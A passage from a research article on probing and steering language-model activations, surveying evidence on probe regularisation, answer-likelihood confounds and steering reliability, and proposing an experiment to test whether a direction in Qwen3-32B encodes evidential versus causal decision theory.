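where n is the number of examples and λ is the ridge penalty, which is zero for least squares. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and n is 8,000. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target gets a least-squares weight of 1/4. Another direction has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and no real relation to the target. Its covariance in the sample will still typically be about 0.01/√8,000 ≈ 0.00011 by chance, and dividing by its tiny variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1.1. The irrelevant direction therefore dominates the probe. With λ = 10,000, the value that worked best on Llama, the two weights become about 0.19 and 0.0001.

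Testing the probe on new examples does not always reveal the problem. On new birth years, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, which would have been a warning. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state random process, the least-squares probe also predicted new examples better than the ridge probe, even though its direction had almost no effect.

The theory covers only regressions on continuous quantities, so it applies more directly to probes for utility or risk than to the logistic probe on Qwen3-32B. The language-model evidence comes from one model. Zhu and colleagues' Lasso regression for risk also penalises large weights, which should help, though not in exactly the same way. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty that works best under intervention. They chose and evaluated their own penalty on the same data, so evaluating it on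 separate problems would give a fairer estimate.

### Concepts and likely answers

Even if a direction changes the model's answers, the experimenter may be wrong about what it represents. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that directions named after concepts such as correctness or safety actually track how likely the model is to give each answer. An answer's "basin" is all the texts that lead to it, and the basin's "mass" is their total probability. In Newcomb's problem, "one box" and a page of argument that ends in one-boxing would belong to the same basin.

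Correct answers are usually also likely ones, so Yu and colleagues separated correctness from probability. They trained two probes to score correct answers higher than wrong ones, the first on questions where the model gave the correct answer more probability and the second on questions where it gave the wrong answer more. On new questions, the first probe picked correct answers more often than a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability, and the second picked them less often than the baseline. This happened in all twelve combinations of four models and three question sets.

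They also trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to score the more likely one higher. On science questions, this probe picked the correct answer for Qwen2.5-7B 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline.

The effect of steering reversed in a similar way. Yu and colleagues built a vector for Gemma-3-4B by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. Adding it favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, whether correct or wrong.

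Despite these results, the models may still represent correctness. The second probe could have fitted its training labels by detecting either correct answers or unlikely ones, so the result shows only that probability was easier for the probe to use. A model with a mistaken belief would also give the wrong answer more probability because it takes that answer to be correct, so the experiments cannot distinguish a direction for likely answers from one for answers the model believes. All four models were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the steering reversal comes from only one of them.

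The hypothesis matters for decision theory because most models usually choose EDT's answer, so a probe that separates EDT answers from CDT answers may be separating likely answers from unlikely ones. An experimenter could check this by collecting problems on which Qwen3-32B freely chooses the CDT answer. If the probe labelled those answers as evidential, it would be tracking the model's preference rather than the theory.

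A probe applied before the model answers has a related weakness. Yu and colleagues could predict from the last token of the prompt how concentrated a model's answers would be. Given two questions, their predictions correctly identified the one with more concentrated answers 63% to 78% of the time. A probe might therefore detect that a model's answers to Newcomb's problem will concentrate on one choice without detecting which choice.

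### Why steering works better on some problems than others

A steering vector can have a positive average effect and still fail on many prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 250 contrastive pairs for each, and tested them on 500 other prompts per behaviour. The vectors worked on average, but about a third of the answers moved in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

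Two properties of the training activations predicted how well a behaviour could be steered. The first was how closely the difference within each pair aligned with the average difference, which in the earlier notation is the average cosine between eᵢ − cᵢ and δ. The second was the gap between the two classes along the average difference, relative to their spread. Anyone with the Qwen3-32B activations could calculate both before trying to steer.

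But close alignment does not guarantee good steering. When Braun added instructions or examples to the training prompts, the differences became much more closely aligned, but the vectors steered no better on average. The added text may have introduced the same difference into every pair. The EDT and CDT answers could also produce closely aligned differences just because they use the same few words.

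Some of the variation in steering is predictable. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined steering with examples in the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, and encouraged it to answer as one of five personas, such as a narcissist. In their model, the log-odds of an answer that fits the persona are roughly

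a + b × m + c × N^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and the other terms are constants fitted to the data. The model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. Half of the statements called for "Yes" and half for "No", so a vector that merely promoted one of these words could not explain the result. The test did not require the model to predict the effect of a vector on a new task, though, which would be harder.

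The formula shows why the same intervention can look strong in one study and weak in another. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but a probability of 1% only to about 7%. If a model already one-boxes 99% of the time, an intervention that moves it towards EDT can raise that rate by at most one percentage point. Experimenters should therefore compare log-odds and choose problems on which the model is undecided.

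Strong steering also creates a measurement problem. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses it by separating preference from "utility", the paper's term for the ability to give a coherent, valid answer. For a pair of opposite answers, preference is the log of the ratio of their probabilities, and utility depends on the sum. Suppose a model gives "one" a probability of 0.60 and "both" 0.30, and steering changes these to 0.06 and 0.01. The odds of one-boxing have risen from 2 to 6, but the probability of a valid answer has fallen from 90% to 7%.

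In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to steering strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength increased in either direction. Weight edits and LoRA produced similar curves. The sum of two probabilities measures validity well when the answer is a single label, but less well for long answers, because a model can word a good answer in many ways. Reporting both preference and utility would have made the Llama-3-8B experiments easier to interpret.

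Xu and colleagues also express steering and LoRA in a common form. If a layer computes Wh + b, steering changes b, so it adds the same vector to every activation. LoRA changes W, so its effect depends on the activation. Kimi's training could therefore have changed its answers to problems with copies without changing its other answers. A single steering vector is less able to do this, so a failure to reproduce the change in Kimi by steering would not show that the change has no internal mechanism.

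### Long reasoning and closed models

Steering may work less well on the many recent models that reason at length before answering. Liu and Sreedhar applied the same method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and to R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but learned to reason at length. In the ordinary model, the rate of biased answers changed steadily with steering strength, from 31% at one extreme to 69% at the other. In the reasoning model, the rate varied by only 5 percentage points and showed no consistent trend, even though a probe could still detect the bias.

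Liu and Sreedhar draw a narrow conclusion from this. They used fixed steering strengths without adjusting them to each model, and say that adjusting the strength during generation or steering more layers might work. Their results for Qwen-3-8B bear more directly on decision theory. The model's activations had a different geometry in thinking and non-thinking mode, and patterns from one mode did not transfer to the other. This is a reason to doubt that a direction found in Qwen3-32B's non-thinking mode would also work in its thinking mode, although the two modes share weights.

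An informal experiment in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* suggests that model size may also matter. The author tried to steer Gemma 3 models into misidentifying a caracara, a kind of falcon, as an owl. The smaller models gave the wrong answer, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would make a well-known fact unusually hard to override. A choice on which the model is undecided may be easier to change. One commenter tested a different steering method on four Gemma 3 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, and reported no clear decline with size.

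Long reasoning also makes it hard to know where to place a probe. In a response to the market-stall game in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Kimi argued twice for slashing its price before deciding to hold it. Near the end, it was still considering whether different random seeds might make the copies independent. A probe could correctly detect causal reasoning in the early paragraphs and still fail to predict the choice.

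An experimenter can probe the model at many points in its reasoning and force an answer at each, as Okcu and colleagues did with gpt-oss-20b. Steering is harder to apply across the whole reasoning process. The model can reconsider if steering stops early, while steering throughout can change the written arguments as well as the final choice.

Outside researchers also cannot read or change the activations of closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they can only vary the prompt and record the answers. Studies of open models are an imperfect substitute, because on DTBench a model's attitudes vary with its capability. If an open model and a closed one made the same choices across many problems, researchers would have reason to suspect a shared mechanism, but the closed model's developer would have to run the internal tests to confirm it.

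### A proposed test for EDT and CDT on one model

The experiment proposed below combines the strongest features of these cases. Qwen3-32B is a suitable model because its weights are public, it can answer with or without a chain of thought, and Mráz and Shenk have already steered its free choices about money.

The experimenter would start with free choices in Newcomb's problem, varying the predictor's accuracy p and the visible sum v. The hidden prize would always be $1 million. Measuring money in millions, EDT values one-boxing above two-boxing by

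(2p − 1) − v

and CDT values it by −v, whatever the accuracy. One can combine the two with an evidential weight w, which is 1 for a pure EDT agent and 0 for a pure CDT agent. In a logit model of choice,

log-odds of one-boxing = a + b × (w × (2p − 1) − v)

Here a is a general tendency to take one box, and b measures how strongly the choice responds to the money. Varying v reveals b, and varying p then reveals w.

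Each problem would also have a version in which a machine fills the opaque box *after* the model chooses. With probability p the machine follows the same rule as the predictor, and otherwise it does the reverse. The choice now affects the contents, so all three theories give EDT's recommendation and w should be 1 for any of them. The numbers are the same in both versions, so any risk aversion should affect the model's choices in both.

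Some problems must separate the theories from one another and from a habit of one-boxing:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% predictor, $500,000 visible | Both | One | One | One |
| 80% predictor, $800,000 visible | Both | Both | Both | One |
| Box filled after the choice, 80%, $500,000 visible | One | One | One | One |
| Both boxes transparent, million in view, 99% predictor, $1,000 in the other | Both | Both | One | One |

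The first two rows have the same predictor accuracy, so a probe could not separate them just by reading "80%".

The acts would have neutral labels such as "J" and "K", because familiar action words affected the results in Llama-3-8B. The labels and their order would be swapped in half of the prompts. Every prompt would end with the same sentence, which removes the layer-0 artefact found in Qwen3-32B.

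The experimenter would then train a ridge probe to predict the log-odds of one-boxing from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They would hold out whole scenarios for testing and use a separate set of scenarios to choose the layer and the penalty. The probe would have to outperform a regression on p, v and word counts.

The experimenter would then steer the model at several strengths on the remaining scenarios, both along the probe's direction and along the average difference in activations between EDT and CDT answers. The strengths should be small fractions of the activations' usual length, and the effects should be compared with those of at least 100 random directions of equal length. If none of 100 random directions had as large an effect, the chance that another random direction would have one is about 1%. The experimenter would also clamp the activations' component along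 the direction being tested at its average value. If the model normally uses that direction, clamping should make its choices less sensitive to the predictor's accuracy.

The main question is which term in the formula the steering changes. Suppose that a is 0, b is 10 and w is 1. The table compares two effects that look the same in the ordinary problem, a fall in w to 0.5 and a fall in a to −3:

| Probability of taking one box | Unsteered | w falls to 0.5 | a falls to −3 |
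|---|---|---|---|
| 80% predictor, $500,000 visible | 73% | 12% | 12% |
| Box filled after the choice, 80%, $500,000 visible | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| Coin-flipping predictor, $100,000 visible | 27% | 27% | 2% |

In the first row, the experimenter could mistake a general push towards two-boxing for a move towards CDT, but the other two rows distinguish the two. The formula cannot distinguish a lower w from a belief that the predictor is less accurate. For example, halving w has the same effect as believing that an 80% predictor is right only 65% of the time. The experimenter should therefore also ask the model, under the same steering, how likely the box is to be full given each choice.

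Different patterns of results would support different explanations:

| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Steering changes w only where the prediction comes first, stated forecasts stay the same, and random directions have little effect | The direction affects how much the model counts evidence that its act does not cause |
| Steering changes w and the stated forecasts together | The direction affects beliefs about the predictor |
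| One-boxing changes by a similar amount in every version, in log-odds | The direction promotes an act |
| The effect reverses when the labels swap | The direction promotes a word |
| Steering strengthens whichever choice the model already preferred | The direction tracks likely answers |
| The probe predicts choices, but steering and clamping have no effect | The model does not use the direction, or has the same information elsewhere |

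The transparent-box problem would help to distinguish EDT from FDT. If steering raised w but the model still took both transparent boxes, the direction would fit EDT better. If steering also made the model take only one transparent box, the result would fit FDT, provided that the model still took both boxes in the $800,000 problem. If it took only one box there too, a habit of one-boxing would be the simpler explanation. Parfit's hitchhiker could be used to check the result with a different story.

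The number of scenarios matters more than the number of samples from each. If steering worked on two-thirds of scenarios, as it did on Braun's prompts, about 40 of 60 independent scenarios would move in the intended direction. A result at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 1% of the time (two-sided). With 15 scenarios, 10 successes could easily happen by chance. Experimenters should therefore report the effect on each scenario as well as the average.

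The last stage would repeat the free choices and the steering in thinking mode, with forced answers at regular intervals during the reasoning. The experimenter would steer some runs only before the reasoning, some throughout and some only at the final answer. If early steering changed the first forced answers but not the final choice, the reasoning would have overridden it. If only steering at the final answer worked, the vector would probably be promoting a response after the model had finished reasoning. If the effect lasted from the start of the reasoning to the final choice and still appeared as a change in w, that would be much better evidence that the direction influences how the model decides.
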